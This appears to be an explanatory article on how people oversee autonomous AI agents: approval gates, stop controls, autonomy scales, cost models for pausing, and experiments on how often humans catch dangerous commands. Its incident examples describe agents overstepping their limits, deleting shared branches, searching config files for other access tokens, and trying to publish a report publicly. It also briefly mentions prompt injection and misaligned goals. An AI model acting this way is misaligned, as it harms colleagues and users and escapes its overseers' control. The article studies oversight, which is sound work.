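# Human intervention points and interruption in the control of autonomous AI agents

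## What a human intervention point is

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task by using tools to take actions, such as running commands, editing files, filling in web forms and sending messages. A human intervention point is any moment during the agent's run when a person can approve, correct, redirect or stop it. At some of these points the agent has to wait for an answer, while at others it carries on unless someone who is watching steps in. People who build and study agents disagree about how many intervention points a task should have. Some see pauses mainly as an inconvenience to users that better agents will make unnecessary. Others see them as a way to control the agent that is worth keeping even when it annoys people, because an agent with access to real files and accounts can do serious damage.

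### The agent loop

Most current agents run on the same cycle, which *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The user's request goes into a prompt, together with instructions and a list of available tools. From this prompt, the language model produces either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call, for example to list the files in a folder. If it requests a tool call, ordinary software around the model carries out the call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model produces a message without a tool call, and control then returns to the user. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

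Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, works the same way. Anthropic's developer guide *Agent loop* follows a request to fix failing tests. The model runs the test suite, and three tests fail. It reads two files, edits one, runs the tests again and reports that they pass. The task takes four passes through the loop, and none of them requires a person to take part.

The model never acts on the files itself. It emits text that names a tool and some arguments, and the surrounding software, called the harness, runs the tool. On every pass, code can therefore hold, change or refuse the call between the request and its execution. Anthropic explains that after a refusal, the model receives a rejection message in place of the tool's output and typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed. A refusal therefore does not by itself end the run, but the harness can end it with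 nobody present by capping the number of passes or the money spent.

### Where a person can enter

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case, adapted from the company's internal incident log, in which a developer told an agent to "clean up old branches" in a code repository. A branch is a separate line of work on the same code. Some branches exist only on the developer's machine, while others sit on a shared server where colleagues may depend on them. The agent listed the branches on the server, matched their names against a pattern and issued a command to delete the matches, though the developer may have meant only the local branches.

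A person could have entered this task at several places. The earliest is a plan review, where the agent writes out what it intends to do (list the branches, pick the stale ones, delete them locally and on the server) and waits for approval. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal et al., 2025) presents a Microsoft research prototype that shows the plan as a list of plain-language steps. The user can edit the steps directly, and nothing runs until the user accepts them. Our developer would have struck out "on the server" and prevented the incident, assuming the plan was that specific.

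The agent might also pause to ask a clarifying question, such as whether the task covers only local branches or the shared ones too. In Magentic-UI, a coordinating model checks each request for ambiguity before it plans. Once the task is running, it turns to the user only after the other components have failed, because the designers wanted to interrupt people as little as possible. They say they arrived at this rule through informal use of the system, because they had no ground truth for when an interruption is right.

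An approval gate holds an action after the agent requests it and before the harness executes it. The harness displays the delete command and runs it only if the developer approves. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found such gates in 15 of the 21 production agent systems they examined. A gate need not cover every action. The developer can use a standing rule, which is a permission decided in advance, to let the agent list branches freely while still requiring it to ask before deleting any.

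If there is no gate, or the developer has approved the command, the user can still interrupt. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes two ways to do this. Pressing Escape cancels the running tool call and leaves the agent waiting for instructions. If the user types a correction without pressing Escape, the run continues and the model reads the message once the current tool calls have finished. A correction typed during a batch delete would therefore arrive after the branches were gone.

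In a takeover, the person does part of the work by hand. Magentic-UI gives the user control of the agent's web browser as soon as the user intervenes, and asks the user to tell the agent about any changes before it resumes. An agent that resumes without knowing about the changes may redo or undo what the person just did.

An emergency stop is cruder because it shuts the activity down without giving new direction. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 30 widely used agents and found documented ways to pause or stop 20 of them. Four others had no documented stop option even though they run autonomously, and on some business platforms the only options are to stop all agents at once or withdraw the deployment. The survey relied on public information and did not test the products, so some undocumented stop options may well exist.

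The last intervention point is the review after the agent finishes, when the developer reads its report and checks the result. The value of this review depends on what the developer can still reverse. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so a bad edit is easy to undo, but Anthropic warns that these snapshots do not cover actions on remote systems. The agent's undo therefore cannot restore the deleted server branches, though someone may have another copy.

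*Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) groups the common arrangements more broadly into approval before execution, review after execution, and escalation triggers. With an escalation trigger, the agent runs freely until a risk signal appears, such as an irreversible operation, sensitive data or low confidence, and then halts for a person. A trigger is a rule for when a gate should appear, so it can be added to most of the mechanisms above. The paper treats the amount of autonomy as a harness setting that an operator can adjust for each task and tool.

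### Two meanings of "interruption"

The word "interruption" covers two different events. The agent can interrupt the user's work with an approval prompt or a clarifying question, and the user can interrupt the agent's run by pressing the Escape key. Mozannar and colleagues distinguish the two, but a lot of discussion does not.

A prompt may take someone's attention away from something else, and the agent sits idle until they answer. A stop comes from someone who is already paying attention, but it puts the agent's unfinished work at risk. A prompt appears whether or not anyone is watching, while a stop depends on a person noticing trouble in time. People who complain that interruptions make agents useless are probably thinking of prompts, and those who insist that agents must be interruptible are probably thinking of stops, so both could be right about the same product.

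A single count of interruptions would be misleading because, as people gain experience with an agent, they accept fewer interruptions from it but interrupt it more often themselves. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared Claude Code users by experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was above 40%. New users interrupted the agent in 5% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages), and experienced users did so in around 9%.

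Anthropic thinks this shows a change in how people supervise, from checking each action to watching and stepping in. That seems plausible, but the interruptions are weak evidence that people prevented harm. When Claude classified the reasons for them, it found that people were supplying missing technical context or corrections in the largest group (32%), and in another 17% they stepped in because the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much. Claude Code also asked for approval by default at the time, whereas current versions start in a mode where an automated reviewer, a model that judges proposed actions in place of a person, makes most of those decisions.

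### In the loop and on the loop

A human *in the loop* is a required step in the agent's cycle, and the run cannot continue until the person answers. A human *on the loop* watches from outside the cycle and can step in. The two arrangements differ in what happens when the person does nothing. For example, if the developer is at lunch when an agent is ready to delete branches, the agent waits if the developer is in the loop but deletes them if the developer is on the loop.

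Writers often use "in the loop" both when an agent must wait for a person and when a person can interrupt it. Magentic-UI describes its whole system as human-in-the-loop, including the pause button. Anthropic estimated that 73% of tool calls made through its public API had a human in the loop "in some way", but this doesn't show how many of those calls waited for a person. A product can also switch between the two arrangements. HubSpot's Breeze, a tool for building business agents, requires approval by default, but according to Staufer and colleagues, its agents can run without approval when triggered by an event such as a data change.

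### Levels of autonomy

Engineers were ranking ways to divide control between humans and computers long before language models. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied remotely controlled underwater vehicles and their manipulator arms, and their report became the source of a ten-level scale of automation. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) restated the scale in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. At level 1 the human does everything, and at level 2 the computer offers a full set of alternatives. At level 5 the computer carries out its own suggestion if the human approves. At level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto and then acts, so a human who does not respond blocks the action at level 5 but allows it at level 6. At level 10 the computer acts without regard to the human. Some hardware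 of the period also let operators interrupt it. The operator of one experimental arm at MIT could press a stop button, which made the arm wait for a signal to continue, or pull on the control stick to take over at once.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes a five-level scale for present-day agents and names each level after the role it leaves to the user.

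| Level | User's role | What the agent does | How the user keeps control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps on request; may suggest actions | Plans and directs all the work |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares planning and execution | Edits the plan; can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Plans and executes, and seeks the user's advice | Gives feedback; can pause the run and request changes, but may have no way to take over |
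| 4 | Approver | Contacts the user only when blocked or before consequential actions | Supplies credentials; approves or rejects |
| 5 | Observer | Makes every decision itself | Reads activity logs; has an emergency off-switch |

The approver ranks above the consultant because the agent does more on its own under an approver. An approver only says yes or no to what the agent has already worked out, while a consultant helps shape it. An approval gate alone doesn't determine an agent's level. Level 1 agents also wait for approval before they carry out a suggestion, but they do less than level 4 agents between one approval and the next. Feng and colleagues worry that approvers will start rubber-stamping, a problem close to what others call approval fatigue, the decline in attention that comes from answering many prompts.

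Their main claim is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent can be at a low level if its developer makes it consult the user before each action, and a weak one can be at level 5 if its job is simple and well contained. A survey of products by Staufer and colleagues partly supports this. It used the scale to place chat assistants at levels 1 to 3 and browser agents at levels 4 and 5, even though many of these products use the same few families of models. Once a user has sent a request to Comet, Perplexity's browser, they have no easy way to steer the agent until it finishes.

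### Why an agent may need stopping

Anthropic lists four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action, and the deleted branches could illustrate any of them. One reason is that the agent is overeager, meaning it understands the goal and is trying to help but goes further than the user would approve. Anthropic explains its own branch incident this way. In another case from its log, an agent hit an authentication error and began searching configuration files for other access tokens without asking.

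The agent may also make an honest mistake about how far an action reaches, such as mistaking a colleague's branch for its user's. It may follow instructions that an attacker planted in a file, a web page or a tool's output to redirect it. Or the model may be misaligned and pursue a goal of its own. Anthropic was not seeing this last problem in practice when it wrote the post, in the Claude Opus 4.6 period.

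All four causes would put the same delete command in front of the developer, and Anthropic's answer in each case is to block it. The cause still affects which intervention points can help. A clarifying question depends on the model registering some doubt, so it suits a vague request but does little against a confident mistake. There is also no reason to expect one from an agent that an attacker has redirected or that has its own motive for keeping quiet. Approval gates and stop controls belong to the harness and work without the model's cooperation, as long as the agent cannot tamper with them. However, they need a person who recognises the problem. Anthropic singles out overeager behaviour as tricky to catch because there is no hostile reasoning to find and the action looks like reasonable problem-solving.

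## What a pause costs and what it buys

Decades of interruption research support the case against pauses. The case for them rests on the shorter argument that some actions cannot be undone. Much of the disagreement is about quantities that can be compared in a single inequality, though it sounds like a clash of values.

### When to act, ask or do nothing

Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) gave the cost view its mathematics by working out when software should act for its user, ask first or do nothing. Its test case was LookOut, a program that read the email the user had open and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. LookOut could then open the calendar with the details filled in, ask whether the user wanted this, or do nothing.

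Suppose first that the program can only act or do nothing. Let g be how much better it is to act when the user wants the service, and h how much worse it is to act when the user does not. Acting has the higher expected value once the probability that the user wants the service exceeds p* = h / (h + g). If an unwanted calendar window is as bad as a wanted one is good, this threshold is 50%. If it is three times as bad, the threshold is 75%. Horvitz pointed out that the threshold rises when the user is deep in another task, because an unwanted window does more damage, and falls when the user is in a rush and would miss the help more.

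The program can also ask the user before acting. Asking is usually better than taking an unwanted action but worse than taking a wanted one without asking, so it is the best choice when the probability that the user wants the action lies between two thresholds. Suppose a wanted action scores 1 and an unwanted one 0. Doing nothing scores 0.4 if the user wanted the action and 1 if not, while asking scores 0.9 if the user wanted it and 0.8 if not. The program should then do nothing below 29%, ask between 29% and 89%, and act above 89%. If the user is busy and the scores for asking drop to 0.7 and 0.6, the program should ask only between 57% and 67%.

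This favours fewer questions only because a stray calendar window is harmless. If the unwanted action scores −100, as deleting a colleague's work might, the program should ask unless it is at least 99.9% sure. For the busy user, the threshold is only slightly lower, at 99.7%. An agent with delete rights should therefore ask nearly every time, under the same rule by which LookOut should leave people alone. The rule treats each decision separately, and Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Should Users Check?* that this makes it a poor fit for long tasks, where one step depends on another.

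### Choosing the moment

How much a question disrupts a person's work depends on when it arrives. *Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People* (McFarlane, 2002) describes a hypothetical operator steering an unmanned aircraft while eight software agents watch for events that could affect the mission. The agents could interrupt at once (immediate), signal that they have a message and let the operator choose when to look (negotiated), go through an assistant that picks the moment (mediated), or save everything for fixed times, such as every 15 minutes (scheduled).

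McFarlane tested the four methods on 36 people playing a video game in which they had to catch figures jumping from a building. The game never paused. A small task, matching shapes or colours, came up 80 times in each four-and-a-half-minute round. The table gives the main results, some of which are ties.

| Method | How the matching task arrived | Did best on | Did worst on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | Covered the game at once | Promptness and completeness of matching | Accuracy of matching; number of switches |
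| Negotiated | Flashed briefly, then waited for the player | Accuracy in the game; player preference | Promptness and completeness of matching |
| Mediated | Usually waited until few figures were falling | Efficiency in the game; completeness of matching | Predictability, as players saw it |
| Scheduled | Appeared every 25 seconds | Number of switches | Accuracy in the game; promptness of matching |

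McFarlane concluded that negotiation works best overall, but that immediate interruption works better when small delays matter. A quarter of the players still ranked negotiation third or last.

An approval gate on a coding agent is closest to the negotiated kind, since the prompt waits in its window until the user looks. The delay holds up the agent but only loses time, because the action has not run. The exception McFarlane had in mind is an alert that a running agent is already doing damage. People also made more wrong matches when they could not put off the matching task, so a badly timed prompt may disrupt the user more and help them catch fewer bad actions. Matching coloured shapes is very different from judging a shell command, though, and I would not expect the effect to be the same size.

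Bailey and Konstan (2006), in *On the need for attention-aware systems*, isolated the effect of timing. Fifty people did short tasks, such as adding numbers or filling in forms, and also had to deal with news summaries and stock decisions. One group got these interruptions in the middle of a task and the other got them between tasks. The mid-task group took 3% to 27% longer on the main tasks, made twice as many errors, and reported 31% to 106% more annoyance. Since the workload was the same, holding a message back for a few seconds until the person finishes something could avoid much of the disruption. Designers could build agents that wait in this way, but a coding agent usually has no information about what its user is doing in another window.

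### Getting back to work

Answering a prompt may take two seconds, but the person then has to return to what they were doing. Iqbal and Horvitz (2007), in *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks*, logged the computers of 27 Microsoft employees for two weeks. People who switched to an email or chat alert spent 8 to 9.5 minutes on average before they went back to any of the programs they had left. They then took about another 11 to 16 minutes to settle into the suspended work. After 27% of alerts, they stayed away for more than two hours from the window they had been using.

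Individual delays varied enormously around these averages, and the alert didn't cause all of the delay, because people who opened their email also read and answered other messages. Iqbal and Horvitz (2010) later found that users know notifications distract them but still value being kept informed.

Programmers seem slow to restart as well. In *Resumption Strategies for Interrupted Programming Tasks*, Parnin and Rugaber analysed about 10,000 recorded sessions from 85 programmers. In only 10% of the sessions that involved editing did the programmer make a first edit within a minute, and in about 30% it took over 30 minutes. But the recordings do not show why the programmer had stopped before each session, and some of the time before the first edit was probably spent on debugging that needed no edits.

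People are often said to need 23 minutes and 15 seconds to refocus after an interruption. The figure comes from Mark (2008), who actually measured how long people took to resume interrupted work on the same day. People worked on about two other activities before resuming, so most of that time was not spent refocusing.

In one experiment, however, people worked faster when they were interrupted. Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008), in *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, had 48 people answer batches of emails while a pretend supervisor either interrupted them every two minutes or left them alone. Excluding the interruptions themselves, an interrupted batch took about 20.5 minutes and an uninterrupted one took 22.8. People wrote slightly less when interrupted but made no more errors. Their average stress rose from 6.9 to above 9 on a 20-point scale, and their frustration rose too. Counting only lost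 minutes could therefore understate the strain a day of prompts puts on someone.

None of these studies involved approving an AI agent's actions. A developer who is watching the agent may lose only the seconds it takes to read a command, while one who has moved on to other work may lose several minutes to the same prompt. At an assumed wage of $90 an hour, ten seconds costs $0.25 and ten minutes costs $15.

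### The idle agent

A pause also delays the agent's own work. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that business customers who use auto mode, where an automated reviewer replaces most approval prompts, submit about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes) than those who do not. Teams that adopt auto mode may already differ from the rest, and more pull requests need not mean more useful work. Still, Anthropic describes customers who run research agents overnight and review the results in the morning, and an agent that stops at midnight to wait for approval loses the rest of the night.

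Pauses can also save time. Zhou and colleagues note that one unnoticed error can spoil everything after it and force the user to start again, though confirming every step can make using an agent as slow as doing the job by hand.

### The last moment before the effect

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that neither testing an agent in advance nor reviewing its output can replace human judgement during the run. Developers build agents to be flexible, so testers can't list every sequence of actions an agent might take. Output review misses some errors and comes too late to prevent irreversible ones.

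In an example Anthropic gives from its staff's use of Claude Code, an upload to an internal drive failed, and the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. The automated reviewer blocked the command before it ran and prompted the user to decide what to do next. Blocking it at that point had almost no downside. Had the command run, anyone could have copied the report, and taking it down would not have removed those copies.

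A pause also lets a person make the decision. Mitchell and colleagues trace the idea of a human in the loop partly to aviation, where the person's job is to prevent unintended harm, and partly to autonomous weapons, where it is to authorise consequential actions. A better agent reduces the need for the first job, but not obviously for the second. If an agent is about to delete branches that a team shares, the developer may know that a colleague still needs one of them. Even if nobody needs them, the team can reasonably expect that a person chose to delete them and can explain why.

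This is a good argument for having an attentive, informed person at the gate, but it doesn't show that the person there will be attentive or informed. Mitchell and colleagues themselves think current agents wear down the attention and skill that oversight needs.

### Both views in one expression

Suppose an agent proposes a single action that has probability q of causing a loss L, which refusing it would avoid, and otherwise yields a benefit B. With no gate, the expected value of the action is (1−q)·B − q·L.

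Now add a gate. The reviewer blocks a share d of harmful actions, which is the catch rate, and wrongly refuses a share f of good ones. The pause costs c either way. The expected value becomes (1−q)·(1−f)·B − q·(1−d)·L − c. Subtracting the first value from the second shows that the gate is worth having when

q·d·L > c + (1−q)·f·B

The left side is the average harm that the gate prevents. The right side is the loss from pausing plus the good work that the reviewer turns away. A reviewer who approves everything has d = 0 and f = 0, so the gate prevents no harm and only adds the loss from pausing. A reviewer who refuses everything has d = 1 and f = 1, which amounts to barring the agent from taking the action. A reviewer adds value by telling harmful actions from good ones.

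L covers only the avoidable loss. If the user can restore an edited file from a snapshot in a few seconds, L is small however bad the edit was.

Suppose, for illustration, that one action in 1,000 is harmful, a pause costs $0.25 and the reviewer never refuses a good action. The two catch rates come from an Anthropic experiment in which people blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

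| Avoidable loss (L) | Catch rate (d) | What the gate buys (q·d·L) | After the $0.25 pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 17% | $1.70 | +$1.45 |
| $10,000 | 5% | $0.50 | +$0.25 |
| $1,000 | 17% | $0.17 | −$0.08 |
| $1,000 | 5% | $0.05 | −$0.20 |

The gate breaks even at a potential loss of about $1,470 with a fresh reviewer's higher catch rate and $5,000 with a tired reviewer's lower one. With either reviewer, it saves money when $10,000 is at stake and loses money when only $1,000 is.

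The result is sensitive to the other inputs. If the pause costs $15 because the user had turned to other work, the break-even loss at a 17% catch rate rises to about $88,000. If only one action in 10,000 is harmful, none of the four gates in the table is worth its cost. If the tired reviewer also refuses one good action in twenty, each worth $5, the lost value cancels the $0.25 margin in the second row. Few people deploying an agent know q to within a factor of ten, so the expression is more useful for ranking gates than for estimating their dollar value.

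A gate can also pass this test and still protect very little. With $10,000 at stake, the expected loss without a gate is $10 per action. The fresh reviewer reduces it to $8.30 and the tired one to $9.50. Both gates save more than the $0.25 they cost, but most of the expected loss remains, and reducing it much further would require a much higher catch rate.

### Prompts share one supply of attention

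The two catch rates in the table come from early and late in a session, so the value of a prompt depends on how many came before it. The calculation so far leaves this out, because it treats each gate separately and gives it a fixed catch rate. Adamczyk and Bailey, in *If Not Now, When?*, call user attention "a scarce resource", and every prompt uses some of it.

Suppose a session contains one action with $10,000 at stake. If it is the only gated action, the gate nets $1.45. Now suppose the developer, to be safe, adds 50 routine prompts before it, each with $1,000 at stake. These prompts lose 8 to 20 cents each, or $4 to $10 in total. They also lower the catch rate to 5% by the time the important prompt appears, so the dangerous action is more likely to get through and the benefit of gating it falls from $1.70 to $0.50.

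A fuller test would therefore add the damage to later prompts, s, to the cost side: q·d·L > c + (1−q)·f·B + s. In this example, s averages 2.4 cents per routine prompt when one important gate follows and about 24 cents when ten follow, which is nearly as much as the pause itself. Some gates that look worthwhile in isolation will fail this test.

Users can also withdraw their attention. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts, which removes the useful prompts along with the pointless ones. Yet Claude Code users can be demanding when a pause gives them something to judge. They reject 39% of Claude's plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. The gap suggests that people have not simply stopped reading, though it is not a clean measure of attention because plans probably contain more to disagree with.

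Continuing to reduce prompts won't necessarily keep making people more careful. Mitchell and colleagues draw on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983 called an irony of automation: the more a system does by itself, the less practice and awareness its operator has when it needs help. A developer who gets one prompt a week may read it closely and still not know what the agent has been doing. Anthropic's experiment showed that attention fell as prompts accumulated within a session, which is weaker evidence about what happens when prompts become rare.

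### What the expression leaves out

The expression adds up the burden of pausing and the losses from mistakes without regard to who bears them. Pausing an agent before it deletes shared branches takes the developer's time, but colleagues lose their work if the deletion is a mistake. A developer who weighs only their own time and losses will want fewer gates than the team would.

An organisation may want a named person to be accountable for approving a payment, even if that person almost never catches a bad one. But if the reviewer sees dozens of prompts an hour and can't realistically judge them, the approval shifts blame to the reviewer without giving them much control. Mitchell and colleagues complain that the burden of oversight already falls almost entirely on users, who lack the means to do it well.

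Consent is different because it matters even when q is zero. Someone may want to see a message before an agent sends it in their name, even if the message is good and they would have approved it, but the expression treats that pause as a net loss of $0.25.

The hardest cases are losses that are very large or that nobody can estimate. Expected value treats a one-in-1,000 chance of losing $10,000 as equal to a certain loss of $10. That is reasonable for a company that runs thousands of such actions, but much less so when the loss would close the company. If L is large enough, almost any gate passes the test, even with a low catch rate, and the remaining risk may still be intolerable. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, even though the people in its experiment missed most of the dangerous commands. The advice makes sense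 if someone checking one important change looks more carefully than a tester clicking through a long series of prompts. That seems likely, but the experiment did not test it.

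## What people catch when asked to approve an action

Two experiments published in August 2026 measured how often people refuse harmful actions when asked to approve them. People blocked about 14% of dangerous commands in one and about 60% of unauthorised actions in the other.

### Dangerous commands in a coding session

The lower figure comes from Anthropic, which hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt changed, so approving it did no damage.

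The testers refused the command 143 times out of 1,053, a catch rate of 13.6%. Auto mode, Anthropic's automated reviewer, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic reports two of the four combinations below (800 and 6), and the other two are calculated by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

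Testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. If they had also checked whatever auto mode let through, the catch rate would have risen from 89.0% with auto mode alone to 89.6%.

The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people. Testers who clicked through quickly may have been more likely to reach a fiftieth prompt, so part of the drop may reflect differences between testers rather than tiredness. Anthropic does not report how the study chose when to show the command. Tiredness also can't explain most of the misses, because testers who saw the command early still approved it about 83% of the time.

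People may have been less careful than usual because they were working in a test environment, where they could not damage their own code. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and published the result in the post announcing that auto mode would become the default. The post does not include the number of harmless commands that the testers or auto mode refused in the experiment, which matters because a reviewer that refused everything would have scored 100%.

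In real use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many of them click through by reflex, but the rate alone is weak evidence of that, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands if one in 1,000 were harmful.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is consistent with the experiment, but a model graded the harm, and people who choose manual approval may do different work from those who choose auto mode.

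### Everyday actions beyond the task

The higher figure comes from Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*. Yan recruited people in the United States who do not work in software and had them supervise a simulated assistant through a scripted day of email, travel and errands. The analysis covers 113 of them. The assistant proposed 18 actions, and the day's tasks required 11 of them, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for. They included buying a $25 lounge pass, reading the user's bank transactions and posting publicly that the user was travelling.

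Each person used one of three designs. In the first, every action waited for the person's approval. In the second, a model had reviewed the actions in advance, letting eight run and sending ten to the person. In the third, people wrote standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

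| Design | People | Overreach blocked | Prompts per person | Average time spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | 34 | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| Automated review with escalation | 44 | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| User-written standing rules | 35 | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds, including writing the rules |

The people asked to approve each action allowed 94% of the required actions, so they were not simply refusing everything. In the second design, the model flagged all seven overreach actions, but people then approved 46% of them. When an automated reviewer escalates an action, the person's answer determines whether it is caught. Claude Code's auto mode avoids this in most cases by blocking the action without asking a person.

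Standing rules did worst, even though only 10 of the 140 rules were "allow". Another 16 were "never", and the other 114 were "ask", which put off the decision until the action came up. The 35 people in this group faced 245 overreach actions between them. "Never" rules stopped 31 and "allow" rules let 15 run. The remaining 199 went to prompts, where people approved 133.

That is an approval rate of 67%, against 40% among people asked to approve each action. Yan could not determine why. People who had chosen "never" saw fewer prompts, which left a more permissive group answering them, but this doesn't explain the whole difference. Under standing rules, 60% of all overreach actions ran, with or without a prompt, compared with 40% under per-action approval. Writing the rules may have made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk, but Yan did not test this. The difference in blocking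 between standing rules and per-action approval remained statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons, while the difference between standing rules and automated review did not.

People sometimes approved actions they had ruled out a few minutes earlier. Before the task, Yan asked everyone how the assistant should handle eight example actions. People with standing rules later saw 56 prompts to approve overreach that they had said the assistant should "never" do, and they approved 24. They may have reconsidered when they saw the details. People in all three groups reported feeling in control, so that feeling was a poor guide to how much overreach they had stopped.

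### Why the two results differ

Bad actions were far more common in Yan's study, where 7 of the 18 actions were overreach, than in Anthropic's test, where testers met one dangerous command in a session that could run past 50 prompts. People asked to approve each action in Yan's study refused 60% of the overreaching actions and 6% of the required ones, so about 87% of their refusals were right. If they behaved the same way when only one action in 1,000 was bad, about 1% of their refusals would be right. Most people would then learn to refuse less often and would miss more of the bad actions.

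The prompts were also easier to understand. "Read your recent bank transactions" takes no technical knowledge to understand, but people can miss a deletion in the middle of a shell command.

Session length seems to matter less. Anthropic's testers caught about 17% early in their sessions, so shorter sessions would narrow the 46-point gap by only three or four points.

The two studies also counted different things as bad. Yan counted a call to the airport to confirm a flight as overreach, and 30 of the 34 people asked to approve each action allowed it. Without that action, their catch rate would have been 68%. Someone who approves $12 of travel insurance may want it, but nobody wants to run the commands that Anthropic's testers saw. Some of the approvals in Yan's study were therefore not mistakes, and leaving them out would widen the gap.

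Yan's participants only had to judge the assistant's actions, and they had just answered the eight example questions, five of which described overreach. Anthropic's testers also had coding work to do and had received no such warning.

Nobody has tested how much the frequency of bad actions, the wording of prompts or the competing work contributed to the gap. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers judged requests from an agent, half of which were bad. Those who saw only a short description of each action caught 45% of the bad requests. People can therefore catch far more than 14%, even with an uninformative prompt, when bad requests are common and judging them is their only task. This suggests that frequency and undivided attention matter more than wording, although the people and tasks differed too.

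For now, Anthropic's figure is probably the better guide for a developer who approves shell commands for hours at a time, while Yan's is more relevant to someone who is occasionally asked a plain question about their own money or messages.

### What developers report

Surveys suggest that inattentive approval is also common outside experiments. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers how often they approved seven types of agent action without close review. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 64 (61%) often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share among the other developers was 67%, and the difference was not statistically significant.

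The 61% is a broad measure because it includes developers who approve internet access without checking closely but read every deletion request. Even so, about one in five developers often approved access to passwords or other sensitive files without close review. Reviewing the code afterwards is no substitute for checking each action first, because a deleted file or a leaked password may leave no trace in the code.

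Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported no such knowledge. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Knowing about a problem probably didn't make developers less careful, but it evidently wasn't enough to make them review every type of action closely.

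Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed others, 107 of whom answered questions about permission requests. About 48% said they read the requests carefully, 34% skim them and 21% approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. 77% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% at requests they did not expect.

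A person has to read a request to notice that it is dangerous, so people can't save their attention for the dangerous ones. This may be why Anthropic's testers approved commands that most developers would presumably refuse if someone pointed them out. Deadlines make people read even less. One interviewee described having three hours to deliver something and said, "I'm not going to read anything."

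In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had set the agent to run without asking. In 31, the approval prompt did not give the user enough information to judge the action. Six involved both.

These reports can't show how often people catch harmful actions, because people rarely post about damage that a prompt prevented. They suggest, though, that careless reading is only part of the problem. Many people never see the prompt because they have turned prompts off, and some who see it have no way to judge the request. For example, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do.

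### Why people approve bad actions

One cause is habituation, in which people respond less and less to something they see repeatedly. Most prompts are harmless, and a dangerous one looks much like the rest. An interviewee described the effect of a run of similar requests to Salerno and colleagues: "I stopped caring." Approval fatigue can combine this habit with ordinary tiredness. Rest may relieve the tiredness, but more harmless prompts will strengthen the habit.

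Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. An approval prompt encourages this bias because the agent has already decided what to do and is usually right. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent that produced correct code, code that visibly failed or code with a silent defect. Participants readily spotted the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran general checks that could not reveal the defect, and others saw evidence of it but misread it.

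The people in that study reviewed finished code, so the study did not measure approval prompts directly. But a bad command awaiting approval also produces no error, because it has not run yet.

People also tend to miss a target more often when it rarely appears, which is a familiar problem in airport baggage screening. An approver who almost never sees a harmful command gets little practice at recognising one and has little reason to expect that the next approval prompt matters.

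The loss of practice in Bainbridge's irony of automation takes effect more slowly. In a preliminary study by Dissanayake and colleagues, one interviewee said, "my coding skills are getting rusty".

Some of this reduced attention is sensible. In the same interviews, people checked less when the stakes were low or the agent had done well before, and examining every step of a reliable agent's work would be wasteful. But a long run of good results on routine tasks may make people less careful about an unusual action to which that record does not apply.

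### Whether oversight degrades the overseer

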